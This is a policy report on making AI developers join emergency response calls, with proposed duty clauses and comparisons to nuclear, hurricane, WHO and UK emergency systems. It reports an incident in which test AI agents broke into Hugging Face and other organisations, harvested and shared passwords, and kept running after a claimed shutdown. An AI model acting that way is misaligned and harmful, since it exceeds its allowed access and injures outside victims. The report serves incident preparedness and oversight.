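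Dividing members into a core and specialists addresses much of this. A dozen organisations can join one call, and a specialist joins only for the job it can do. Organisations on the call need not have a vote. A developer that recognises its own agents should stop them at once and tell the others afterwards, just as Hugging Face shut out the intruders without asking permission.

The events of 2026 offer little support for the objection. Most of the avoidable delays happened because somebody who could have helped was absent, and when OpenAI reacted slowly on 19 July, nobody outside the company was involved. But no large group responded to any of these incidents, so we cannot judge from them how well one would work. A core of fifty would probably be a mistake, and pressure to expand the core would come quickly, because organisations may see membership as a mark of importance.

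Tiers also depend on knowing the kind of incident, which may not be clear for days. The first signs of an AI emergency would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure. The core should therefore call specialists on suspicion and release them early. Calling an irrelevant regulator wastes an hour of its time, whereas leaving out the owner of the agents caused a week's delay in July. Hugging Face would have reported an attack by unknown criminals, and a list for that kind of incident would have included the police. OpenAI would have been on the call only because every frontier developer was.

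## What should a duty to attend require of a company?

OpenAI already had staff on call on 27 June 2026, when its monitoring tool raised the alarm, but they let the test continue. A duty to attend must therefore require somebody to answer and also specify what that person can do and what they must bring.

| Clause | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Contact point | Keep one phone number and one secure address that a trained person answers at any hour |
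| Representative | Send someone who can pause tests, suspend accounts and restrict a model without asking permission |
| Deputy | Name at least one substitute with the same authority and access |
| Joining time | Answer within 15 minutes, have the representative on the call within 30, and add technical staff within two hours |
| Information | Search its own systems for whatever the victim has found, and bring the relevant logs, model details and customer records |
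| Clearance | Have someone with a security clearance within reach at all times |
| Evidence | Copy logs, files and model versions before deleting or rebuilding anything, unless the delay would let the harm spread |
| Release | Stay until the lead agency lets it go |

No AI law yet sets joining times, so these figures are a starting point for exercises to correct.

### The people on the call

In Australia, a warning from OpenAI sat overnight in an inbox for public tip-offs. A victim's urgent question to a developer can be delayed in the same way, and the contact point exists to prevent that. The person who answers need not be an expert, but must know which colleagues to call, even at night.

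The representative needs authority like that of a ship's qualified individual, which a pipeline coordinator lacks. It should extend to stopping any internal test and suspending any customer's account. Withdrawing a product that millions of people use is a bigger decision, and a company could fairly reserve it for a senior executive, provided the representative can reach that executive by phone within the joining time. The company also needs a working way to shut its systems down. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a House bill that would require top AI companies to build the means to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. An employee who expects blame for a needless stop will hesitate, so the company should promise in writing not to punish anyone for a stop made in good faith.

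The deputy covers nights, holidays and weekends, like the one in July when agents broke into Hugging Face. The deputy should also attend in the representative's place if the representative runs the test that is under suspicion.

Security clearance matters when a foreign state may be involved, because it lets officials share secret intelligence with the company. But it should not be a condition of joining the main call, because the person who best understands the model may be a foreign citizen who cannot get clearance. Officials can discuss the intelligence separately with an employee who has clearance.

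### How fast is fast enough?

An AI incident can move too fast for a meeting to keep up. According to OpenAI, an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face logins on 10 July and posted them where other agents could use them. By the next day, agents were extracting passwords from Hugging Face's production servers and sharing those too.

A joining time can still limit the human part of the delay. OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its tests on 19 July, while Britain's AI Security Institute stopped its own within an hour. Getting a decision-maker onto a call within half an hour is demanding, but a company with a proper rota could manage it.

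The duty should also encourage companies to act before they join. An engineer who receives an alert that plausibly matches a running test should pause the test first and explain afterwards, since an hour's pause disrupts little. For a public product, where a pause is much more disruptive, the engineer could cut the agents' internet access or slow them down. As agents get faster, governments should ask for more of these measures to be automatic. Cutting the time allowed for joining from 15 minutes to five would help little, because people still have to wake up and log in.

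### What to bring, what to keep and when to leave

The evidence linking OpenAI to the attack consisted only of two passwords, a server address, and an account on another company's service where the agents had stored files. Any developer could check such items against its own records without telling a rival how its models work. The clause should therefore require every company on the call to search its records, but require further disclosure only from a company that finds a match. That company would share logs of what its agents did and say which model they ran on, which safeguards were off, and what the agents could reach.

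Customer records need more care. A developer or compute provider should hand over names only for accounts linked to the incident, and only to an agency with the legal right to see them. Its competitors on the call do not need to know who its customers are.

Preserving evidence can conflict with containment. OpenAI found Hugging Face's passwords among files it had saved from the agents' storage account. The files were publicly accessible, so OpenAI had good reason to remove them quickly, but if it had deleted them without keeping copies, it might have taken longer to make the connection to Hugging Face. OpenAI also wiped and rebuilt compromised machines, which stops an intruder but can erase traces of the intrusion. Where copying takes minutes, a company should copy the evidence before deleting files or wiping machines. The model is also evidence, since investigators may want to run it again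 under controlled conditions.

The lead agency should decide when a company's part in the response is over. OpenAI's teams had reported by 23 July that all work involving the suspect family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. The lead agency should release uninvolved companies within an hour or two, and keep the responsible one until someone has checked that its systems have stopped.

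None of these clauses obliges a company to follow the group's advice. The company must turn up, search and share, but it can refuse a request to shut down a product unless the government has emergency powers to order the shutdown. Separating the duty to attend from any duty to obey makes it easier to accept and to pass into law.

### What protections would companies want?

A company will call its lawyers right after its engineers, and the lawyers will advise saying as little as possible unless the law makes it safe to talk. Confidentiality is the easiest protection to justify, because publishing details of an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a House subcommittee that companies need to know when information they volunteer to agencies might become public. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic,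 Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Secrecy also protects companies from embarrassment. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, other AI executives were pressing it for more detail, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive wanted the details released for the industry to study. OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after publicly disclosing the incident, so a legal deadline of 60 days after release would be realistic. Until then the discussion could stay private, but victims should immediately get everything that concerns their own systems.

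Companies would also want limits on how agencies use what companies tell them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties or lawsuits. That fear is reasonable in Washington, where Andrew Ferguson helps lead the Super Intelligence Force and also chairs the Federal Trade Commission.

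The law could bar agencies from using a representative's statements on the call as evidence against the company, while leaving them free to demand the underlying logs under their ordinary powers. If the protection also covered the facts, a company could shield damaging evidence by mentioning it on the call. Lies and deliberate omissions should get no protection. The Forum adds that companies will withhold information if sharing it triggers a duty to report it. In an emergency, attendance could count as the company's first report, so that speaking openly on the call wouldn't require more paperwork that night.

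### Can rivals share information without breaking competition law?

US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices, output and similar matters, so a call between all the leading AI developers looks risky. Much of the recent argument, however, has been about agreements to slow AI development rather than calls about incidents. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow the pace of development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined him the same day. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing legal safe harbours give only partial protection.

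Officials were unsympathetic to the industry's request for an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," Ferguson said, meaning that the combination would shield the big companies from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

Sharing evidence during an attack carries much less antitrust risk, because details such as two passwords and a server address reveal nothing about prices or release dates. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the current head of the department's antitrust division, Stanley Woodward, alluded to that statement in September and offered to meet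 with any AI company that had a concern. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has said the company needs no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The best argument for a new law is that guidance does not bind private litigants, who can sue even when officials approve. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks that is meant to keep antitrust uncertainty from deterring legitimate cooperation. The bill would let companies share information about defined AI security risks and coordinate limited delays or restrictions. Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI argued that companies with this legal protection would "lose the excuse for staying silent" (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). PolicyRisk's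 *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* lists the bill's conditions, which include written notice to the Justice Department, limits on how companies use the information, and court injunctions against conduct that harms competition.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, and a Bloomberg source said it had been included. But a response arrangement need not wait for the exemption. Updated guidance would cover the exchange of technical evidence. The harder case is a call on which all the developers agree to switch off a feature or postpone a release. In that case, the lead agency should make the request to each company separately, set an end date and keep a written record. That would make it harder to use an emergency as cover for a cartel.

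### Who is liable for a shutdown?

Suppose the group asks a compute provider to stop a set of machines, and stopping them would also take down a hospital's scheduling system. If the hospital could sue, the provider might refuse or spend an hour consulting lawyers. The provider should be protected from such a lawsuit if the lead agency made the request, someone recorded it, and the provider carried it out with reasonable care.

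The hospital has still lost money through no fault of its own. A government that grants immunity should therefore pay compensation, then recover the cost from whoever caused the incident. The immunity must never cover the incident itself. A developer that lets its agents escape must still compensate the victims of the escape, even if it does a great deal to help catch the agents, though a court might take that help into account.

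### Could companies' own policies create the duty?

Frontier developers already publish safety policies and could add a promise to attend without legislation. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2026 conference paper by Mengesha, argues that these policies work well for deciding when a company should hold back its own model but do little to prepare it to work with others once prevention fails. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set capability levels that trigger stricter safeguards inside the company. Cloud providers and governments cannot learn from these what the company would do in a crisis, so Mengesha thinks the crucial conversations might first take place during one.

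Mengesha's explanation is that everyone benefits from a well-coordinated response, but the costs fall on the company that keeps staff on standby or slows its work. Vague promises also leave a company more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players who did not know where the danger point lay stopped contributing enough to avert a disaster, even though they understood the stakes.

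Responders cannot rely on a company's help if its policy makes that help optional. xAI wrote in its framework that, on learning of an imminent threat, "we may notify and cooperate with relevant law enforcement agencies", if it decided that this was warranted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework a score of 25% for sharing information with industry and government.

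Mengesha proposes a public register of responses. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file plans for a shared set of scenarios, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would use. A public authority would look for gaps and contradictions between the plans. Good plans could improve a company's chances of winning government contracts, and a company that failed to act when a trigger in its plan occurred would forfeit a bond.

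The register would show in advance whether two companies were each expecting the other to act. Mengesha concedes that organisations might file impressive plans that they cannot or do not intend to carry out. The events of July point to another weakness. OpenAI's trigger would probably have been evidence that its agents had attacked someone, and it lacked that evidence for a week. A duty to attend works better in this case because someone else can trigger it by raising the alarm.

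### Contracts and procurement

Governments can also write the duty into their purchasing contracts. A US Senate bill introduced on 29 September, S. 5601, would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report acute national security risks within 72 hours. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* explains that the bill covers companies that have or are seeking at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, and that either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years or use a model from a company that has. These companies would have to recertify their security information every 90 days. The same contracts could require a supplier to join a call within half an hour, and an agency can change the terms at the next renewal.

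A duty imposed through procurement reaches only companies that sell to the government. In May, the Pentagon left Anthropic out of a round of AI agreements after a dispute over military uses of its models. A duty that rested on those agreements would have missed Anthropic, whose agents had broken into three other organisations. Contracts between companies could fill some of the gap. If compute providers made attendance a condition of renting large numbers of chips, the duty would cover internal tests as well, unlike a condition on sales. But a provider may be reluctant to enforce that condition against its best customer.

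### What would a statute add?

A statute can bind every company above a threshold, whether or not it sells to the government. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made 34 proposals for a future UK AI bill. They would let ministers obtain information from AI companies in a crisis, direct what the companies do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Under the wider plan, which Gevao summarises in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, companies would also report serious incidents, and the leading ones would take part in regular tests of the country's readiness.

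The Centre argues that Britain relies on voluntary commitments that are "imperfect and fragile", and on emergency laws that Parliament wrote for other purposes. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that ministers who needed action within hours might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything". Emergency preparation also suits a country that does not want to regulate the models themselves, because it involves assuming that dangerous models will be in use and planning for the consequences.

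*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models from public use. Members of Congress questioned the legal basis, another company sued, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls by the end of June. So a government without a power designed for such incidents may still act, but it will spend part of the crisis arguing about whether it has the authority.

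The Centre's powers and a duty to attend solve different problems. A minister can only direct a company after learning which company to direct. In mid-July nobody knew, so it would have been unclear whom to order to hand over information. The duty to attend brings the companies together while that is still unknown, and the minister can use the powers if one of them then refuses to act.

A sensible order would be to sign an agreement now, add the duty to contracts as they come up for renewal, and then pass a statute to bind companies that have not agreed to attend. The agreement would also give legislators some experience to draw on when writing the statute.

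### Would a voluntary arrangement work better?

Candour is a good argument for voluntary participation. A law can compel a representative to join a call but not to be helpful, and someone who attends under threat of a fine may bring a lawyer and answer only what is asked. Trust also makes people quicker to mention a half-formed suspicion, which no legal definition of an incident would cover. *AI Security Priorities* ranks advance information and incident sharing second in importance among the field's needs. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels than start new institutions, because building on trusted relationships is faster.

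The main existing channel between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members have agreed to share information on flaws in frontier models, threats to those models, and dangerous capabilities. They may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, including preparing for incidents. In a February 2026 update, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. That is an achievement among fierce competitors, but outsiders cannot tell how large it is. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how companies use the agreement were unclear.

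The agreement was also slow to set up. The Forum received its mandate to build sharing channels at its launch in July 2023, but members didn't sign the agreement until March 2025, 20 months later. By comparison, the first pipeline directive came roughly three weeks after the Colonial Pipeline attack, and Canada's phone companies needed nine weeks.

Membership is a bigger problem. Hugging Face does not belong to the Forum, so it could not use the one channel through which it might have asked all the large developers about the attack. The Forum plans to bring in non-members, starting with other frontier developers, but that would still leave out most victims. It is also exploring what to share with governments. Its brief separates information sharing from incident response, which it describes as led mainly by the affected developer.

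In 2026, with no law compelling it, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen passwords, but took 30 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach. Hugging Face was already looking for a culprit, whereas Services Australia had noticed nothing. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that voluntary disclosure works best when the affected organisation already knows something is wrong.

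The two approaches can coexist. Near misses and early warnings can stay in a voluntary channel, because openness matters most there and nobody needs an immediate answer. The duty to attend should begin when someone is being harmed or soon will be.

### What should happen to a company that stays away?

The June draft of a federal AI bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would fine the largest developers up to $1 million a day for breaking its rules. A daily fine suits a missing document much better than a six-hour absence, because the damage may be done before the first day ends and a frontier developer could treat the fine as a routine expense. A penalty for each missed call-out, set as a share of revenue, would be harder to ignore. Mengesha's bond has the added advantage that the government already holds the money.

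Most enforcement should happen before any emergency. The lead agency can ring each contact point without warning several times a year and publish which companies answered on time. A company that missed a test would get a deadline for fixing its rota, and one that failed repeatedly would be fined or lose government contracts. A company should have a defence if it failed to join because the incident had knocked out its own network or because its representative was busy shutting down the dangerous system. Penalties should fall on the company rather than its engineers, since few engineers would volunteer for a rota that put their savings at risk.

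### Who pays?

Each company should pay for its own readiness. Filling one seat round the clock takes about five full-time staff, because a week has 168 hours and people take holidays. A frontier developer can easily afford this and probably has a security team on shift already. The public should pay for the lead agency's desk, for security clearances and for the exercises, so that the agency does not rely on money from companies it may have to confront.

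Whoever causes an incident should pay for the response to it, including the wages of staff sent by rival companies and the victim's bill for forensic specialists. At present, the parties have to negotiate or sue over these costs. After the July attack, Hugging Face's chief executive called for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences, but there was no agreed method for calculating that figure. When nobody can identify the cause, or the culprit is a criminal with no money, a levy on the core companies could cover the victim's immediate costs.

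### Small developers and open-source projects

A duty to attend should scale with what a company's AI systems can do. A requirement for five full-time staff would take up half the workforce of a ten-person start-up. Capability is still a better threshold than headcount, because a small company can release a dangerous model. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, scales its duties by capability, with the lightest for companies that only use AI tools built by others.

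A developer below the threshold could register a contact who promises to reply within a few hours and to join the response when the developer's system is involved. Several small companies could share an outside firm that answers the phone at night, as ship owners already do. The firm would need written authority to suspend each client's service, because otherwise it could only pass on messages.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software should have no duty to attend. They have no employer to pay for a rota, and the threat of fines would make some of them quit. But they may be victims of an incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* cites a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, which distributes free software packages, as evidence of the risk that AI incidents go unreported. The lead agency should invite such maintainers, pay for their time and lend them engineers.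 If a company above the threshold publishes a model's weights, it should keep the full duty for that model, because responders will need to ask it which safeguards an attacker could remove.

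## How do other fields declare an emergency?

A developer with staff on duty around the clock can still join a response only after somebody calls it out. In many fields the call-out depends on a declaration, which officials have often made late or looked for reasons not to make. The rules for US nuclear plants leave little room for delay, much less than the systems for American disasters, international epidemics and British civil emergencies have left.

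### Nuclear plants and their four classes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recognises four classes of emergency at a nuclear power plant. From least to most severe, they are Notification of Unusual Event, Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency. The Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Classification Levels* (2022) describes an Unusual Event as a minor problem that is not expected to release radioactive material and requires no action from the public. In a General Emergency, serious damage to the reactor core is happening or imminent, and people nearby may have to shelter or leave.

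Each nuclear plant decides in advance which instrument readings and events trigger each emergency class. Many use guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body. Under NEI (2012), a plant declares an Alert if it expects a radiation dose at the edge of the site of more than 10 millirem, about the same as a chest X-ray. It declares a Site Area Emergency above 100 millirem and a General Emergency above 1,000. Other triggers include power failures, fires and attacks. The person in charge can also declare any class on judgement alone, which covers dangers not listed in advance.

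Suppose a monitor shows more than 15 millirem an hour in the control room at 2 am. The industry guidance classifies this as an Alert, because radiation at that level could keep staff away from equipment they need. The NRC's time limits, with its newer staffing times, are then as follows.

| Latest time | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 2.00 am | The monitor passes the Alert level |
| 2.15 am | The senior person on shift declares an Alert |
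| 2.30 am | The plant has notified the state and county |
| 3.15 am | The plant has notified the NRC, and the first extra staff have reached two emergency centres |
| 3.45 am | The remaining extra staff have arrived |

One of the centres houses engineers who advise the control room, and the other holds repair and radiation teams until they are needed. Under a public draft of the NRC and FEMA staffing guidance, *NUREG-0654/FEMA-REP-1, Rev.2*, the extra staff include three radiation technicians within 60 minutes of an Alert and three more within 90. At a Site Area Emergency the company also staffs an emergency operations facility, where its managers work with government officials. The emergency class determines who is called in, so nobody has to decide that at the time.

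The older guidance, from 1980, aimed for 30 and 60 minutes. The NRC proposed the longer times based on experience and better technology, and still accepts plans based on the old guidance. It shares responsibility for checking plans with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Both agencies use their *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (2019) to judge the plans of plant operators and of the surrounding state, local and tribal governments.

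The NRC (2011) forbids nuclear plants to treat the 15-minute limit for declaring an emergency as a grace period, so a company may not use that time to try to fix the fault and avoid declaring. A shift manager who declares an Alert is not ordering an evacuation. The company classifies the emergency, but state and local authorities decide what the public should do, according to NEI's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*.

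The system depends on its instruments. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Staff thought it had closed because of a control-room light, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. They declared a site emergency almost three hours after the accident began. Regulators wrote the present criteria afterwards, and no US plant has had a General Emergency since, according to the NEI. The evidence on how well the top class works therefore comes from exercises.

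An AI arrangement could tie each emergency class to a set list of people, as other fields do, even before anyone agrees on precise thresholds. If a rule had required a certain kind of alert to bring in a certain manager, OpenAI's on-call staff would not have been left to decide whom to tell on 27 June 2026.

### Hurricane Katrina and the declaration nobody understood

In December 2004 the US government issued a National Response Plan, which called events that needed federal coordination "Incidents of National Significance". The plan took four tests for these events from a presidential directive. An event could qualify if another federal agency asked the Department of Homeland Security for help, if overwhelmed state and local authorities had asked for federal help, if several federal agencies were substantially involved, or if the president told the Secretary of Homeland Security to take charge.

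Under the plan, every emergency or major disaster the president declared under the main disaster relief law also counted as an Incident of National Significance. President Bush declared an emergency in Louisiana on Saturday 27 August 2005, two days before Hurricane Katrina struck. On that reading, the label already applied without further action. But the plan also referred to the Secretary declaring such incidents. Michael Chertoff, the Secretary, formally did so on Tuesday 30 August, the day after the hurricane struck, and put FEMA's director in charge of federal coordination on the ground.

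Chertoff's defenders argued that the formal step was unnecessary because the president's declaration had already had the same effect. A House of Representatives committee disagreed, concluding in February 2006 that Chertoff should have made the designation by the Saturday, when forecasters were predicting that a very powerful hurricane would hit New Orleans. A White House review published the same month criticised the plan for not making clear when the label applied and what had to follow from it.

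The late declaration probably did less harm than this argument implies. FEMA had moved supplies and staff towards the coast before the storm under the president's declaration, and flooding and broken communications would have hampered any response. But the coordinator was appointed only when the Secretary acted, and so missed the days before the flood, when it was easiest to prepare.

The plan's separate annex for catastrophes might have mattered more, because it allowed federal agencies to send help without waiting for detailed requests from the state. The department never activated it, partly because officials believed it was for disasters that came without warning, and they had watched Katrina approach for days.

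The National Response Framework, which replaced the National Response Plan in 2008, abolished the "Incident of National Significance" designation. The framework is always in effect, so agencies can use as much or as little of it as an event requires. This ended the argument over whether anyone had made the formal declaration. The arrangement suits agencies that already have their own powers and budgets and mainly need permission to start early.

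It would suit a duty to attend less well, because a company that can lose money for missing a call-out is entitled to know when the duty began. A sensible compromise is to let officials and companies start working together at any time, but to start the duty only when a named office sends a dated message. The office should be able to send that message before anyone has settled the incident's official category.

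### International health emergencies

The World Health Organization (WHO) declares health emergencies under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. For many years, its highest alert was a "public health emergency of international concern". This is an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease across borders and may require a coordinated international response.

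The WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency after consulting the affected country and a committee of outside experts. The committee cannot veto the decision. In July 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox although the committee had failed to agree on one.

A declaration brings temporary recommendations on matters such as travel and screening. Countries do not have to follow them, so much of the declaration's effect comes from the attention and money it attracts. That attention can also lead other governments to close their borders to a country that has reported an outbreak honestly, which gives the next country a reason not to report.

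Until recently the WHO's Director-General could declare only the highest alert or none at all. The WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when the disease had killed more than 900 people in West Africa. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2015 criticised the delay and proposed an intermediate level of alert to bring in other countries sooner.

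At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, members of WHO's emergency committee also asked for an intermediate alert. When they met on 22 and 23 January 2020, they were divided on whether to recommend declaring an emergency, and complained that a yes-or-no choice was too restrictive. Tedros declared an emergency on 30 January. A review led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf found in 2021 that the declaration could have come at the first meeting, about a week earlier.

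That week might not have made much difference, because even a timely declaration can fail if it doesn't oblige anyone to act. The same review found that many countries did little in February, after the declaration. Some acted only when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, although that word had no legal effect.

In June 2024, countries agreed to add a second level, and the change took effect for most of them in September 2025. The United States rejected it. The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency" when an international emergency involves an infectious disease that meets four further conditions. The disease must be, or be at high risk of, spreading widely in several countries, exceeding what their health systems can handle, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require faster and fairer international action that involves the whole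 of government and society.

The new level sits above the old one, although critics had wanted one below it. Negotiators discussed an earlier alert but left it out of the final text. A higher level may help prompt governments that ignore the first to act, but it doesn't give the Director-General an easier first step. A Director-General who is unsure whether an outbreak is serious still faces the same choice as in January 2020.

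### Britain's unused emergency powers

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets the British government make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, without asking Parliament first. These regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, such as banning an activity, taking over property or giving an official the power to issue orders. They cannot impose military service or ban strikes.

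The Act sets three conditions. An emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen; new legal provision must be necessary to deal with it; and the need must be urgent. Ministers can meet the necessity test if existing law might not work well enough, or if finding out whether it would work risks serious delay.

An AI incident could qualify as an emergency if it threatens serious damage to human welfare by disrupting communications, energy, health services or the supply of money, even if the incident takes place abroad. The break-in at Hugging Face would almost certainly not have qualified, because it put no essential service at risk.

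The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice. The Prime Minister, a Secretary of State or the Treasury's commissioners can make them if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. Whoever makes them must declare that they are proportionate and compatible with human rights. The government must then put them before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable. They lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even if approved, they lapse 30 days after they were made. Ministers can make new ones, and Parliament can amend or cancel them at any time.

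*The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's manual for managing crises, sets out a long route to a decision. The lead department first checks that existing powers are not enough. It then consults the Cabinet Office, obtains its minister's agreement, alerts the lawyers who draft legislation, and chairs a working group of other departments and the devolved governments. The crisis committee COBR must agree the wording. Officials could speed up these steps, and ministers can skip consulting the devolved governments if time is short, but a department that had never rehearsed the process would struggle to finish it in an evening.

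No government has used the Part 2 powers, as the Cabinet Office confirmed in July 2026. Ministers usually rely on emergency laws for particular sectors, such as energy and water, which people in those sectors already know. Britain has no such law for AI, so Part 2 is likely to matter more in an AI emergency than in a fuel shortage.

### Why ministers did not use them for Covid-19

The best evidence on why ministers hold back from using Part 2 comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), which published the advice they received. On 2 March 2020, officials told COBR that using it would carry legal risk. They expected the epidemic to peak in about eight weeks, which seemed long enough to pass a new law, so a court might decide that the need was not urgent and strike down the regulations. They also warned that using the powers for the first time might look like an overreaction or a failure to prepare.

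A briefing for the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, advised that using the Act would "undoubtedly signal lack of grip". It described the Act as meant for crises that give no notice, whereas a pandemic was a "rising tide". American officials had made much the same argument about the catastrophe annex in 2005.

COBR decided there was still time to legislate. Ministers introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March, and it went through both Houses in three sitting days. Johnson announced the first lockdown on 23 March, two days before the bill became law. The lockdown in England rested on regulations under a 1984 public health law, and the new Act contained no specific power to impose one.

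Officials had preferred a new bill partly because Parliament could examine it in advance. But ministers introduced many of the main restrictions through regulations that took effect before Parliament voted on them. Part 2 would have required a vote within seven days and again every month, which ministers had treated as a drawback even though this scrutiny is the public's main safeguard.

The Act's conditions require the need to be urgent but do not mention foresight. A government can see a flood coming for a week and still have an urgent need on the last day. Matt Hancock, then the health secretary, told the inquiry that the Act could be legally binding only for "unforeseen" events, which misreads it. The misreading matters for AI because many people have predicted serious AI incidents. If foreseeing an emergency ruled out the powers, they would be unavailable for almost any AI emergency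 worth planning for.

There were also legitimate reasons to avoid Part 2. Health is devolved, and the leaders of Scotland and Wales wanted to set rules that fitted local outbreaks. The inquiry did not decide whether Part 2 would have been the better choice. The devolution argument would be weaker for an incident involving AI agents, because the response would probably not need to differ between Scotland and Wales.

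The inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, recommended a review of whether Part 2 could give ministers powers for the first weeks while Parliament passes a more specific law. She also asked for clear guidance on when the powers apply. An earlier Cabinet Office review, in March 2022, had found the Act fit for purpose as a last resort. The UK government agreed in March 2026 to the review Hallett recommended and is due to report the results to Parliament by March 2027.

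Clear guidance would help, since the government's documents describe the conditions differently. The Cabinet Office's call for views combines necessity and urgency in one condition and makes proportionality the third. The Act also requires proportionality, but separately from its three conditions. Both versions lead to much the same legal tests, but an official advising a minister at short notice should not have to compare them.

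Ordinary coordination on AI incidents should therefore not depend on Part 2 powers. These powers could be useful if a company refuses to shut down a dangerous system, but ministers will probably hesitate to use them. If companies had to attend only after ministers had made emergency regulations, they might never be called out.

### How the four systems compare

| System | Levels | What leads to a declaration | Who declares | How it ends |
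|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Four | Mostly pre-set readings and events, with room for judgement | The senior person in charge at the plant | The plant closes it when conditions allow, and briefs the authorities |
| US disaster plan of 2004 | One | Unclear: the president's disaster declaration, or a separate decision | Secretary of Homeland Security | No fixed end date |
| International health | Two since September 2025 | General criteria that need judgement | WHO Director-General, after expert advice | The Director-General ends it after advice; recommendations lapse after three months unless renewed |
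| British emergency regulations | One | Three legal conditions that need judgement | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | After 30 days at most; sooner if Parliament refuses approval |

Several emergency levels are better than one when the early signs are ambiguous, if the lowest level requires little work. Declaring an Unusual Event at a nuclear plant means making some phone calls, so a needless declaration wastes little effort. However, people may argue about which level applies. Nuclear plants limit such arguments by using pre-set readings to determine the level, but similar thresholds would be hard to set for a new disease. US officials must form a cyber coordination group for some attacks and may choose to form one for others.

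Automatic rules have a different weakness in that they respond only to what their drafters expected. Instruments can measure radiation at a nuclear plant, but not whether a disease will become a pandemic. The judgement clause in the nuclear guidance is therefore worth copying in any field whose hazards are still changing.

Choosing who declares an emergency means weighing what each party knows against its reasons to delay. The nuclear operator sees the readings first but has commercial reasons to play them down, so the NRC gives it very little discretion. A minister or the head of an international body can see the wider consequences but learns of the event later and has political reasons to wait. Where nobody is both well informed and disinterested, it makes sense to let more than one person start the process.

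An automatic end date can make a declaration easier to accept, because people needn't fear that the powers will become permanent. It can also deter officials from making one, and in 2020 the 30-day limit was one of Hancock's reasons for rejecting Part 2, as he expected a lockdown to last longer. A response that coordinates people without restricting anyone's rights needs no monthly vote, but somebody should still have to confirm regularly that it is worth continuing.

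### Do declarations usually come late?

Reviews after Three Mile Island, Katrina and Ebola all found serious delays, but these cases don't show how often declarations come late. Governments set up inquiries after disasters, and few people study the emergencies that officials declared on time or the incidents that ended before anyone needed to declare an emergency. Investigators also know the outcome, so a warning that looked doubtful at the time can seem obvious to them a year later.

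Some declarations come quickly. The WHO declared an emergency over swine flu on 25 April 2009, within days of the first reports of cases in the United States. The disease proved milder than many had feared, and critics accused the organisation of exaggerating the danger. That experience may explain the slow response to Ebola five years later, but nobody can show that it does.

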